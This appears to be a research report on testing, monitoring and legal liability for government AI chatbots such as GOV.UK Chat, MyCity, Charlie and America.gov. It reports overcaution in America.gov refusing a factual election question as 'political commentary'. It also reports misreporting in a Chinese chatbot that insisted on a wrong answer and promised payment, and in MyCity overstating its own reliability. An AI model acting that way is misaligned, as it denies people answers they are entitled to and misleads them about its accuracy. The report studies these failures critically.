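Beagle+, a similar assistant, gives legal information to people in British Columbia. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% when its developers moved to GPT-4o, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory. Legal experts reviewed more than 5,300 of its conversations, several times the number of answers that reviewers marked in any of the British or Canadian trials. Thomson Reuters reports that further testing and refinement brought accuracy to 99%. The resulting 1% error rate would be a tenth of GOV.UK Chat's, but reviewers of a legal information service may have counted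 very different things as errors than reviewers using a strict government rubric.

### Does accuracy in a pilot hold in live use?

The Government Digital Service reported "the same level of performance" in the soft launch as in the pilot, which is the only direct claim that a public assistant maintained its pilot accuracy. It did not specify whether "performance" meant accuracy, answer rate or speed, or how many live answers were marked. The claim is plausible because the soft launch came only a few months after the pilot and used the same app.

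Live users behaved differently, though. People in the app pilot asked 4.2 questions each in four weeks, while those in the soft launch asked 1.9 each in up to seven weeks. Volunteers in a test probably try questions out of curiosity, whereas many ordinary users come with one problem to solve. Ordinary users may also ask harder questions and are more likely to act on the answers.

The best independent evidence comes from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body that works on tax for people who can't afford an adviser. In May 2026 it asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions, and it reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The assistant correctly answered that £5,000 of bank interest was below the £10,000 threshold at which savings income alone requires someone to register for a tax return, and added that other circumstances might require one.

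GOV.UK Chat gave another answer that was seriously wrong. When asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, it said no. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a large sum.

A third answer was right only if the person's other income didn't take them over the limit. Someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. The assistant began with "No", although the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income and the person hadn't said whether they had any other income. Later in the answer, it suggested checking the threshold. As with pension contributions and Child Benefit, the assistant should have asked about the missing detail first.

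LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90% but cautions that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both results could be correct if GOV.UK Chat is less accurate on tax than on other subjects. For example, if tax made up 30% of questions and GOV.UK Chat got 80% of those right, it would need about 94% on everything else to reach 90% overall. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most. The Government Digital Service could show whether this explains the difference by publishing accuracy for each subject.

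The UK Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews for its caseworkers. In a pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. It gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October, reports that error rates in samples from live use were higher than in the pilot.

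Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it drew its findings from ministers' answers and official responses to information requests. It also found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Even that share could give a fair estimate if it amounted to a few hundred randomly chosen summaries. The more serious problem is that Open Rights Group found no routine quality check on what the tool writes, so caseworkers now receive the kind of faulty summary that the Home Office removed from the pilot.

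The Home Office's error rate can't predict GOV.UK Chat's, because summarising a long interview is a different task from answering a question about tax. But a pilot of either kind of tool can overstate its accuracy in live use if pilot staff remove or correct errors that ordinary users would see after launch.

An assistant can also change after launch without announcement. On 29 September 2026, America.gov answered a question about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by citing official federal assessments. A day later, it declined to answer the same question on the grounds that it was political commentary, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. A change like this can lower the answer rate without changing the accuracy score, so an agency needs to monitor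 both.

### Designing the stages

Each stage can answer some questions about an assistant and not others:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Errors on known questions, and faults introduced by an update | Questions that staff wouldn't think of |
| Invited users | How people phrase questions, and where they get stuck | Problems of people who wouldn't volunteer |
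| Limited public pilot | Accuracy on real questions | Subjects and users that the invitations don't reach |
| Soft launch | Accuracy in ordinary use | The effects of publicity and heavy demand |
| Full release | Rare errors, and effects on call centres | Any error that nobody looks for |

Even a soft launch can leave rare errors undetected. GOV.UK Chat gave about 13,000 answers in its soft launch. If one in 1,000 had been severely wrong, there would have been about 13 severe errors, and a team that checked a random sample of 500 answers would have had a 61% chance of finding none of them.

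The Government Digital Service uses automatic monitoring to flag suspicious live answers for human review. This is a good way to find faults, but the flagged answers can't be used to estimate accuracy, because the monitor misses some errors and flags some correct answers. The agency also needs a random sample. About 250 answers would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, and the soft launch produced that many in a day.

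Checks have to become more frequent as a release grows. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects 2% of questions, and the team reviews answers once a week. At the soft launch's 300 questions a day, about 40 people would get a faulty answer before the review. At 50,000 a day, half the load of the busiest British call centres, 7,000 people would. An agency that multiplies its users by ten would need to find faults ten times as fast to keep each one from misleading more people.

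To find out whether a new version is better, the agency should also run the old version on the new stage's questions and have experts mark both sets of answers without knowing which version produced them. The logs already contain the questions, so most of the extra work is the marking. If the Canadian team had done this in its third trial, it could have separated the effect of improvements in AI Answers from the effect of changing subjects.

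Inviting visitors at random lets an agency measure the assistant's effects on other services, such as phone lines. In the second Canadian trial, the website showed an invitation to use the assistant to randomly selected visitors. If an agency could also track later calls from visitors who did and didn't see the invitation, comparing the two groups would show how many calls the assistant prevents. Surveys can't measure this reliably, because people may not know that their answer was wrong. In the first trial, 22% of people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office, but some of them may have had a wrong answer and called later.

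Such an experiment needs many visitors because few try the assistant. If 2% do, and a fifth of those avoid a call, the invitation reduces the share of visitors who call by 0.4 percentage points. Assuming 10% would otherwise call, the agency would need about 90,000 visitors in each group to detect the difference reliably. A busy government website could reach that number quickly.

People also need another way to get answers during the early stages. Singapore's government began testing a similar chatbot in 2026 and stressed that the chatbot doesn't replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). An agency that cut its phone staff at the start of a pilot would find it much harder to withdraw the assistant later.

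A stop rule written before a stage begins makes it easier to withdraw an assistant. The rule might require the agency to stop the assistant from answering questions on a subject as soon as experts confirm a severe error in its answers on that subject, and to return to the previous stage if a random sample shows that overall accuracy has fallen below the minimum. The GOV.UK app pilot had a simple stop rule, because access ended automatically after four weeks. The team then had to decide whether to release the assistant again, whereas an open-ended pilot continues unless somebody intervenes.

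The rule should also cover people who already received a wrong answer. GOV.UK Chat's users sign in, and the system keeps questions and answers for 12 months. If those records identify the user, the Government Digital Service could show a correction in the app to everyone who asked about giving a house to a relative.

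## What happened where accuracy was not established before launch?

Reporters or auditors found serious faults in four other official assistants after launch. New York City's gave unlawful advice, Canada's tax chatbot failed most of a short test, an American tax chatbot didn't recognise common tax terms, and America.gov changed its answers within a day. In the first three cases, the agency already had figures on its assistant but hadn't fixed the problem in response.

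### MyCity in New York

New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation built a chatbot to answer questions about running a business in the city, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The chatbot went live in September 2023. Mayor Eric Adams announced it the following month, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, The Markup published its tests of the chatbot. The table shows three of the answers, from The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* and a report by Quartz.

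| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | Since 2008 it has been illegal, with some exceptions, to turn tenants away because they pay with rental assistance |
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | A city law from 2020 forbids it |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | Employers may not take them |

These answers might have pleased the landlord or employer who asked, but they would have harmed a tenant, a customer without a bank card or a worker, none of whom had used the chatbot. An agency that considers only how an error harms the user would put such answers in too low a severity tier.

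It is unclear how the city tested the chatbot before launch. OTI gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the New York City Comptroller could not tell from it whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company helped build the chatbot, told a panel in March 2024 that the team had worked through its concerns, "but not as a means to slow things down."

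Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). A city spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". That may be true, but the error rate can't be calculated from the number of accurate answers alone. The mayor's chief adviser compared the chatbot to early MapQuest, an online map service that improved over time. But a driver soon notices that a road isn't there, while a shop owner who turns away cash may not learn of the mistake until a customer complains or the city issues a fine.

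The city also replaced its warning that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content" with one that called it a beta product and told people not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. An agency can easily test for this by asking the assistant about its own limits.

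The Markup found that the city improved some answers over time and seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer. But in March 2025 the city also expanded the chatbot from business rules to general city services, using material from its 311 information line.

### Two readings of the same figures

By 2025 OTI was reviewing the chatbot's answers every week and put their accuracy above 95%. The auditors recalculated the figures for August 2025 and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. OTI had divided by the number of "recorded" prompts, while the auditors divided by all the questions people asked. If the extra questions are ones the chatbot didn't answer, both figures are correct, since OTI's is the accuracy rate of the answers given and the auditors' is the share of all questions that got an accurate answer. But OTI's figure also left out answers that its reviewers had classed as having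 "Room for Improvement", so a stricter rubric would probably have lowered it.

The auditors and OTI also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback. OTI reported about 2.25%, which matches 50 negative ratings divided by all the questions. Neither figure measures how satisfied users were, because about 97% of the answers received no rating.

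The auditors also found that the chatbot could answer the same question differently each time. When they asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, it replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again in the same words. Small changes in wording also affected its answers. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. People who write English as a second language would therefore be more likely to go without an answer.

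OTI rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. One was to test the chatbot systematically for flaws, which OTI said it already did. OTI also accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". The objection is partly valid, because neither the auditors nor The Markup chose questions at random, so their results can't be used to estimate an error rate. But a chatbot with high average accuracy could still give unlawful advice on particular subjects.

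The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed its cost, around half a million dollars, among possible savings. A member of his transition team had suggested removing the chatbot after reading the press coverage. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, 22 months after The Markup's first report, because of a budget gap rather than a test result. In April, OTI was still developing its process for assessing the risks of AI, according to Smart Cities Dive.

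### Charlie and its successor in Canada

The Canada Revenue Agency announced Charlie, a rule-based chatbot for general tax questions, in February 2020. By late 2025, people had asked it more than 18 million questions, and it had cost about 18 million Canadian dollars, according to documents described in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025).

The same documents mention a period when Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" was 70%. The phrase is ambiguous, because a threshold is usually a set minimum rather than a measured result. Nardi takes it to mean that 30% of the replies to the agency's testers were wrong. The article doesn't date the period, so it is unclear how many of the 18 million questions it covers. Charlie answered only two of six questions correctly in the federal auditors' test, which suggests an even lower accuracy but doesn't prove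 it. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would get two or fewer right in about 7% of six-question tests.

Nardi dates Charlie's conversion to generative AI to November 2025, but the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for the minister's officials, describes a more gradual change. A generative beta version answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August. The November release expanded its source material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000.

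The agency said the new chatbot was "approximately 90%" accurate in pre-release tests. It also told Parliament that the exact number of right answers since then "cannot be precisely determined without conducting a comprehensive review of all interaction transcripts". An exact count would require that review, but a random sample would be enough for a good estimate. If experts marked 600 randomly chosen answers and found 90% of them right, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points. The agency already reviews more than 130,000 recorded calls a year, so marking 600 answers would add less than half a percent to the number of items it checks. The Canadian team behind AI Answers did about four times as much marking during its trials.

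The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) gives usage figures for the agency's chatbot during the 2026 tax season but no accuracy figure. Between 23 February and 30 April, people asked the chatbot more than 657,000 questions. If it answered all of them and was still 90% accurate, about 66,000 of the answers were wrong. The agency credits the chatbot with helping users find answers to all 657,000 questions, but the number of questions doesn't show how many people got a right answer.

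### The IRS's collection chatbot

An agency can also neglect the accuracy of a chatbot that doesn't use generative AI. Since December 2021, the part of the IRS that contacts people about unpaid tax and missing returns has run a chatbot with preprogrammed replies. Such a chatbot should be easy to verify because staff can read every reply before the public sees it.

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) describes how auditors tested the chatbot in March 2025. Of the 206 menu paths they followed, 29 (14%) contained a reply that needed improvement, such as one with a broken link or one that supplied a form without explaining how to fill it in. They also typed 53 terms into the search box, and 44 (83%) produced no match or an inadequate reply. The chatbot didn't recognise "Debit Card", and some terms returned computer code. The Spanish version had no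 search box.

The 83% is closer to a rate of unanswered typed questions than to the error rates for GOV.UK Chat or AI Answers. The auditors chose the terms, and most of their examples are missing or unhelpful replies, not false ones. Someone who types "Debit Card" and gets the opening menu again can tell that the chatbot has failed and try the telephone.

Users could report such failures at the end of a session, when the chatbot asked two questions about whether its information had helped. It then thanked them and told them that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. However, IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses.

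The chatbot can pass people on to a live chat with staff, which the IRS began as a pilot in 2017. The IRS made the live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked. For more than seven years, supervision was weaker because the service was treated as a pilot. Managers reviewed one chat per employee each month, but didn't count the reviews towards performance ratings for that reason.

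The IRS had no performance measures for either kind of chat, and its statistics were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed no more than three. Another set of records contained 635,684 codes for how chats had ended, but only 613,056 chats. Even accurate records would not have shown how many chats were resolved, because staff could record a chat as resolved when they had only referred the person to another part of the IRS. TIGTA also found that officials could not support their claim that the chatbot had reduced telephone demand.

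Unlike New York's technology office, the IRS agreed with every recommendation. It reported it had fixed the broken links and inadequate replies and had asked its supplier to add a search box in Spanish.

### America.gov

America.gov's answers about the 2020 election changed less consistently than the first reports suggested. On the morning of 30 September 2026, the day after the launch, the chatbot refused to tell a reporter who had won, but gave the correct result to the reporter's colleague in Arkansas. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, wrote that by that afternoon the reporter was again getting answers like those from the first day. The Straits Times reported that even while the chatbot was refusing election questions, it contradicted President Trump's claim about record inflation under his predecessor.

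Somebody may have changed the chatbot's instructions, but there are innocent explanations too. America.gov runs on two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may treat political questions differently. Either model may also answer a borderline political question one time and refuse it the next. The site stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them, so users may see an old answer after a change. The General Services Administration, which operates the site, didn't immediately respond to Lotz's request for information about the chatbot's restrictions.

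A government can reasonably keep its assistant out of political argument, but who won an election is a matter of official record, and a consistent rule can't both allow and forbid the question on the same morning. The White House promised updates that would provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information". Without a published definition of what the assistant should answer and what counts as accurate, outsiders can't tell whether an update brings it closer to that goal. A public log with the date and purpose of each change would help them distinguish a deliberate restriction from a technical fault. Such a log would matter more once the site handles applications and renewals, as planned.

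### Checks that would have caught these faults

Different faults call for different checks:

| Fault | Check likely to catch it early |
|---|---|
| MyCity's unlawful advice | Questions on each major business law, marked by a specialist |
| MyCity's inconsistent answers | The same question asked several times, with small changes of wording |
| Charlie's low accuracy | A monthly random sample of live answers, marked by tax experts |
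| The IRS chatbot's broken links and unrecognised terms | An automatic link check, and a weekly list of searches with no match |
| America.gov's intermittent refusals | A fixed set of questions asked every hour through the public site |

A sample measures accuracy well only if reviewers mark the answers correctly. In the summer of 2025, MyCity received about 35 questions a day, so OTI's staff could have read every answer. But a reviewer who doesn't know the law on tips may pass a fluent wrong answer. OTI's weekly reviews would also have missed much of the inconsistency, because reading each answer once doesn't show what the chatbot would have told the next person to ask the same question.

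User reports work best for failures that people can see, such as a refusal or a broken link, while specialists are better at finding convincing errors. After The Markup's first report, a tenants' lawyer asked MyCity whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord didn't make repairs, and published the chatbot's unqualified "no". In the United Kingdom, tax specialists found GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about giving away a house. An agency could invite specialists to test its assistant before launch, then give them a direct way to report errors and set itself a deadline for replying.

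Alerts when official pages change would have done little for MyCity, since the rules on rental assistance and cash had been in force for years. They are more useful for a tax agency, whose rates and thresholds change annually. An alert should also clear stored answers. Otherwise an assistant that reuses answers for two hours, as America.gov does, could keep giving the old rule after staff have corrected the page.

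### Telling people about a correction

Fixing an assistant doesn't help people who have already acted on its mistake. The Canada Revenue Agency tells users that it doesn't store their personal information or chat history, so it would struggle to contact anyone its chatbot had misinformed. Not storing this data protects people who ask about debts or illness, and an agency should have a good reason before giving up that protection.

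As a compromise, an agency could let users leave an email address to hear about corrections to a particular answer. It would need to keep only the address and the answer, and could delete both after the relevant tax deadline. It could also publish a dated list of serious errors beside the assistant, which requires no personal data but reaches only people who come back. New York replaced MyCity's chatbot with a notice that the "beta test has ended" and a link to the city's main website. The notice could also have listed the wrong answers about tips, cash and rental assistance, in case any business was still following them.

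### Writing a stop rule that works

If New York's rules had required suspending any subject after a confirmed severe error, MyCity would have stopped answering questions about tips, cash and rental assistance within days of The Markup's report. It could have kept answering questions about licences and trash collection, and officials would not have had to choose between defending the whole service and abandoning it.

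A rule based on samples needs more care, because chance alone will sometimes trigger it. Suppose an agency marks 100 random answers a week and suspends its assistant if fewer than 90 are right. An assistant that is really 95% accurate would fail in about 1% of weeks, but over a year it would have a 45% chance of at least one needless suspension. The agency can reduce that chance to less than 1% by marking a second sample of 100 within a few days and suspending the assistant only if both fail. If accuracy had dropped to 85%, the agency would still have about an 80% chance of suspending the assistant in the first week. After a confirmed severe error, the agency shouldn't wait for a second sample.

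Neither rule would have affected Charlie's successor or the IRS chatbot if nobody was measuring their accuracy. A stop rule therefore also needs a time limit. For example, the assistant could stop answering tax questions if experts haven't marked a new sample in the past two months. The GOV.UK Chat app pilot had a similar time limit.

New York did have a written numerical standard, but it was for speed. Before releasing a public website, city agencies must show that its pages respond in less than three seconds on average, and in less than five seconds nine times out of ten. In OTI's own tests, the button that opened the chatbot took more than 24 seconds to load. The auditors counted this as a failure, but OTI replied that opening the chatbot was a complex transaction, for which the policy allowed an average of 30 seconds. The New York City Comptroller considered it simple because the user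 had only clicked a button. An accuracy rule could lead to a similar dispute over whether an error is severe or an answer merely incomplete, so the agency should include worked examples of each in the rule and name the person who decides.

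## Who bears the loss when an official assistant is wrong, and do any rules set a standard?

The person who relied on the answer usually bears the loss. When tax specialists asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, it wrongly answered no. Anyone who gave away a house on that advice could still owe the tax, because an official mistake doesn't change the law. Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, but people who try to recover a loss from a government face extra obstacles.

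### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule, which didn't allow requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but Air Canada refused.

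Moffatt took the case to a small-claims body in British Columbia and won in February 2024. As the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out, a claim for negligent misrepresentation has five elements:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The defendant made it negligently.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it.
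- The claimant lost something as a result.

The tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. An Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and followed the chatbot's instructions afterwards, which supported the claim that Moffatt relied on it.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

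The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Official assistants usually link to their sources, but if other courts agree with Rivers, a link to the right page won't excuse a wrong answer.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the tribunal's estimate of the bereavement fares with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The difference should have been $670.88 based on the fares and taxes listed in the decision, but the tribunal made two addition errors of $10 each.

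No court has to follow this ruling. In a message to colleagues, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" and its analysis rather superficial (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The ruling also leaves open two questions that matter to an agency. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without discussing how accurate a chatbot has to be. A chatbot that was right 99% of the time could have made the same mistake. The airline also relied on its contract terms but didn't supply them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected it.

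### Later chatbot rulings

A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, later addressed the question of care more fully. In April 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, wrongly confirmed that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two follow-up questions, it gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company and won in May 2026, and has published the judgment.

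Aesthetify argued, as an agency might, that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and similar texts, and that these contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. The court held that the answers were still the company's conduct, because the company ran the chatbot and could control how it communicated. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false titles by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, and the court treated this easy repair as evidence of control.

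The judges also reasoned that, even if the company were liable only for failing to take care, it should have prevented the fault before launch, because patients obviously want to know whether a doctor is a specialist, errors in health care can have serious consequences, and the fault was easy to fix. A court that applied this reasoning to a benefits agency would probably expect the agency to have tested its assistant on questions about claim deadlines, for example. The judges left open whether a company is responsible for errors that a leading question provokes, so the ruling is less helpful to someone whose question contained a false premise.

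The court barred the company from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awarded the association €260 in costs. It based the ruling on unfair-competition law, which covers commercial conduct and so wouldn't normally apply to an agency that explains a benefit. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

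Later that May, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google, whose AI search summary had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. German courts normally hold a search engine liable only after someone has notified it of a clear violation. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that the Munich court treated the summary differently because it contained claims that appeared on none of the pages it cited. The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked those pages. A government that replaces a list of search results with written answers may take on more responsibility for what people read.

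The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in December 2025. A user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received inaccurate information about a campus. When the user tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in that court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

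The court held that the promise didn't bind the company, because the chatbot was neither a legal person nor the company's agent. The company was liable only if it was at fault, and the court found that it had taken reasonable care by displaying prominent warnings and using several layers of industry-standard safeguards. The user also hadn't suffered any actual harm. Neither side appealed. Liang, a lawyer who reviewed the case, concludes that Chinese courts judge how a provider behaved and don't treat an error alone as enough for liability.

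The difference between the chatbots helps reconcile these rulings. The Chinese court stressed that a general chatbot receives a huge volume of unpredictable questions on every subject, so its provider can't review every answer for accuracy. Air Canada and Aesthetify used chatbots on their own websites to answer questions about their own businesses. An official assistant is more like theirs, since it covers a limited set of rules that the government knows. But GOV.UK Chat covers far more subjects than a cosmetic clinic's chatbot, and a court might allow for that.

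No American court seemed to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). California has passed a law that stops civil defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether the AI caused it. DLA Piper thinks the Canadian and German rulings may point towards strict liability in practice, meaning that companies would pay for their chatbots' misstatements however careful they had been.

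### Claims against the US government

An American who receives wrong advice from a federal agency might invoke estoppel, a principle that can prevent someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The Supreme Court has made estoppel extremely difficult to use against the federal government.

In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), farmers in Idaho told a federal insurer's local committee that they were reseeding 400 of their 460 acres of wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded land because a published regulation excluded it. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer by five votes to four, in effect expecting the farmers to know a regulation that the insurer's own representatives had overlooked.

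*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) is closer to what happens when an assistant repeats an outdated page. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his pension. They described a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an out-of-date form. He worked extra hours as a school bus driver, exceeded the new limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only what Congress has authorised. It left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in a case that didn't involve an unauthorised payment.

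The judges in the majority also worried that agencies would give the public less information if they had to pay for their mistakes. This is a serious argument, because people who would have received correct answers would lose out too. It is less persuasive for an assistant, because its owner can measure its accuracy and correct a fault for everyone at once. But an agency could still respond to liability by making its assistant refuse more questions.

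Suing for negligence usually fails as well. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many kinds of carelessness but excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court confirmed that the exclusion covers both careless and deliberate misstatements. Someone with the same evidence as Moffatt would therefore probably lose against a federal agency.

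Under American tax law, the Internal Revenue Service must cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by one of its officers or employees, if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing, gave accurate information and reasonably relied on the reply. The taxpayer still owes the tax. A chatbot's answer probably doesn't qualify, because no officer or employee wrote it. A taxpayer can also argue more generally that there was reasonable cause for the mistake, but then has to persuade the agency or a court.

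### Wrong tax advice in the United Kingdom

Under British law, people can also argue that they had a legitimate expectation. If a public body makes a clear promise or statement about how it will treat someone, a court may stop it from changing course when that would be unfair. But taxpayers may have trouble finding a court or tribunal that can hear the argument, and those who find one often lose.

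In *Sewell v HMRC* (2024), a man phoned the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), before having a caravan built on his land. The adviser told him the work would qualify for a zero rate of VAT, the British sales tax. He later claimed back more than £16,000, but HMRC refused because the rule for new homes didn't cover his caravan. The tax tribunal held that it had no power to consider whether HMRC should stand by its advice. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No FTT jurisdiction for incorrect HMRC advice* (2024), the man should have used judicial review, a separate procedure in the High Court.

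Judicial review probably wouldn't have helped him either. He admitted that he would have gone ahead with the caravan even if HMRC had given him the correct answer, so the advice hadn't changed what he did. Someone who gave a house to a sister after consulting GOV.UK Chat would face the same difficulty. They could show that the answer caused the whole tax bill only if they would otherwise have kept the house.

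The tribunal sympathised with the taxpayer and sharply criticised HMRC. It noted that HMRC often blames taxpayers for failing to contact it, and suggested that HMRC consider "whether that criticism is justifiable" if the advice in this case was typical. The same question arises when an agency encourages people to use an assistant and then penalises someone for following the assistant's answer.

Two taxpayers did better in October 2024, according to Manzini, a tax manager. One of them, the jewellery seller Treasures of Brazil, had registered for VAT and received a message telling it to wait for confirmation before charging customers the tax. HMRC then assessed the company for VAT for the months before the confirmation arrived. The tax tribunal cancelled the assessment, even though guidance on HMRC's website explained the correct rule. It reasoned that a specific statement to a taxpayer should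 override general guidance.

The message was a standard email, as Simmons & Simmons' *VAT registration, output VAT and legitimate expectation* (2024) points out. A chatbot's reply to a detailed question is arguably more specific, so it might also override the page it links to. In the other case, Sandra Krywald submitted three VAT returns late, partly because HMRC had wrongly told her that she needed "opening balances". The tribunal reduced her penalties to zero because she had a reasonable excuse. This kind of relief is the most realistic remedy for many people an assistant misleads, because it doesn't require HMRC to give up any tax.

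The Upper Tribunal's May 2026 ruling in *Queenscourt Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* makes Treasures of Brazil's victory look less secure. The tribunal in the Treasures of Brazil case had followed an earlier decision that allowed it to consider legitimate expectation in some VAT appeals. In *Queenscourt*, two judges concluded that the earlier decision was wrong. They didn't settle whether tax tribunals can hear such arguments under the provision before them, because the answer wouldn't have affected the result. If tribunals can't hear them, taxpayers will have to go to the High Court, which is unattractive when the dispute is over a few thousand pounds.

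Queenscourt, which runs KFC restaurants, reclaimed £75,502 of VAT on pots of dip sold in meal deals. HMRC agreed and repaid the money, but another officer later decided this was a mistake and demanded the money back. The lower tribunal accepted that HMRC's original decision was clear and that Queenscourt had disclosed all the relevant facts. It still allowed HMRC to change its mind, after weighing the company's loss against HMRC's duty to collect the right tax and treat taxpayers alike. The Upper Tribunal approved this approach, although Queenscourt won because its view of the tax on dips was right.

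Fairness to other taxpayers is a strong reason to collect the correct tax even after bad advice. If a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people that a charge doesn't apply, cancelling it for them would leave everyone else paying more than those 1,000 do. But fairness to other taxpayers doesn't require the 1,000 to pay penalties, or the cost of undoing what they did because of the answer.

The public body that runs a cross-government assistant rarely applies every rule the assistant explains. The Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, for example, but HMRC collects the tax. A court would therefore have to decide whether one public body's answer can create an expectation about how another will behave.

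### Negligence and compensation schemes

People in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia can sue public bodies for careless statements in some circumstances. In *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council* (1981), buyers of land asked the council about road-widening plans. Its written reply didn't mention a plan that affected the land, and the High Court of Australia held the council liable. The council had the information, and the buyers needed it for a serious financial decision. The same would often be true when people ask an official assistant a question.

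A claimant still has to show that the public body owed them a duty of care, which is harder when the body published general guidance. A reply to an individual's question is a better basis for a claim, particularly if the question includes the person's circumstances. The doctrine of legitimate expectation helps Canadians and Australians less than it helps the British, because Canadian and Australian courts use it to protect fair procedures, not to enforce a promised outcome.

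Compensation schemes avoid some of these legal obstacles. Australia's federal government runs one for losses caused by defective administration, which can include wrong advice. It can pay people who have no legal claim, but the payments are discretionary. In Canada, the tax agency can cancel penalties and interest that result from its incorrect information, though the tax remains due. British taxpayers can complain to HMRC and then to an independent adjudicator, and can finally ask an MP to refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The ombudsman can recommend compensation but can't force the government to pay it.

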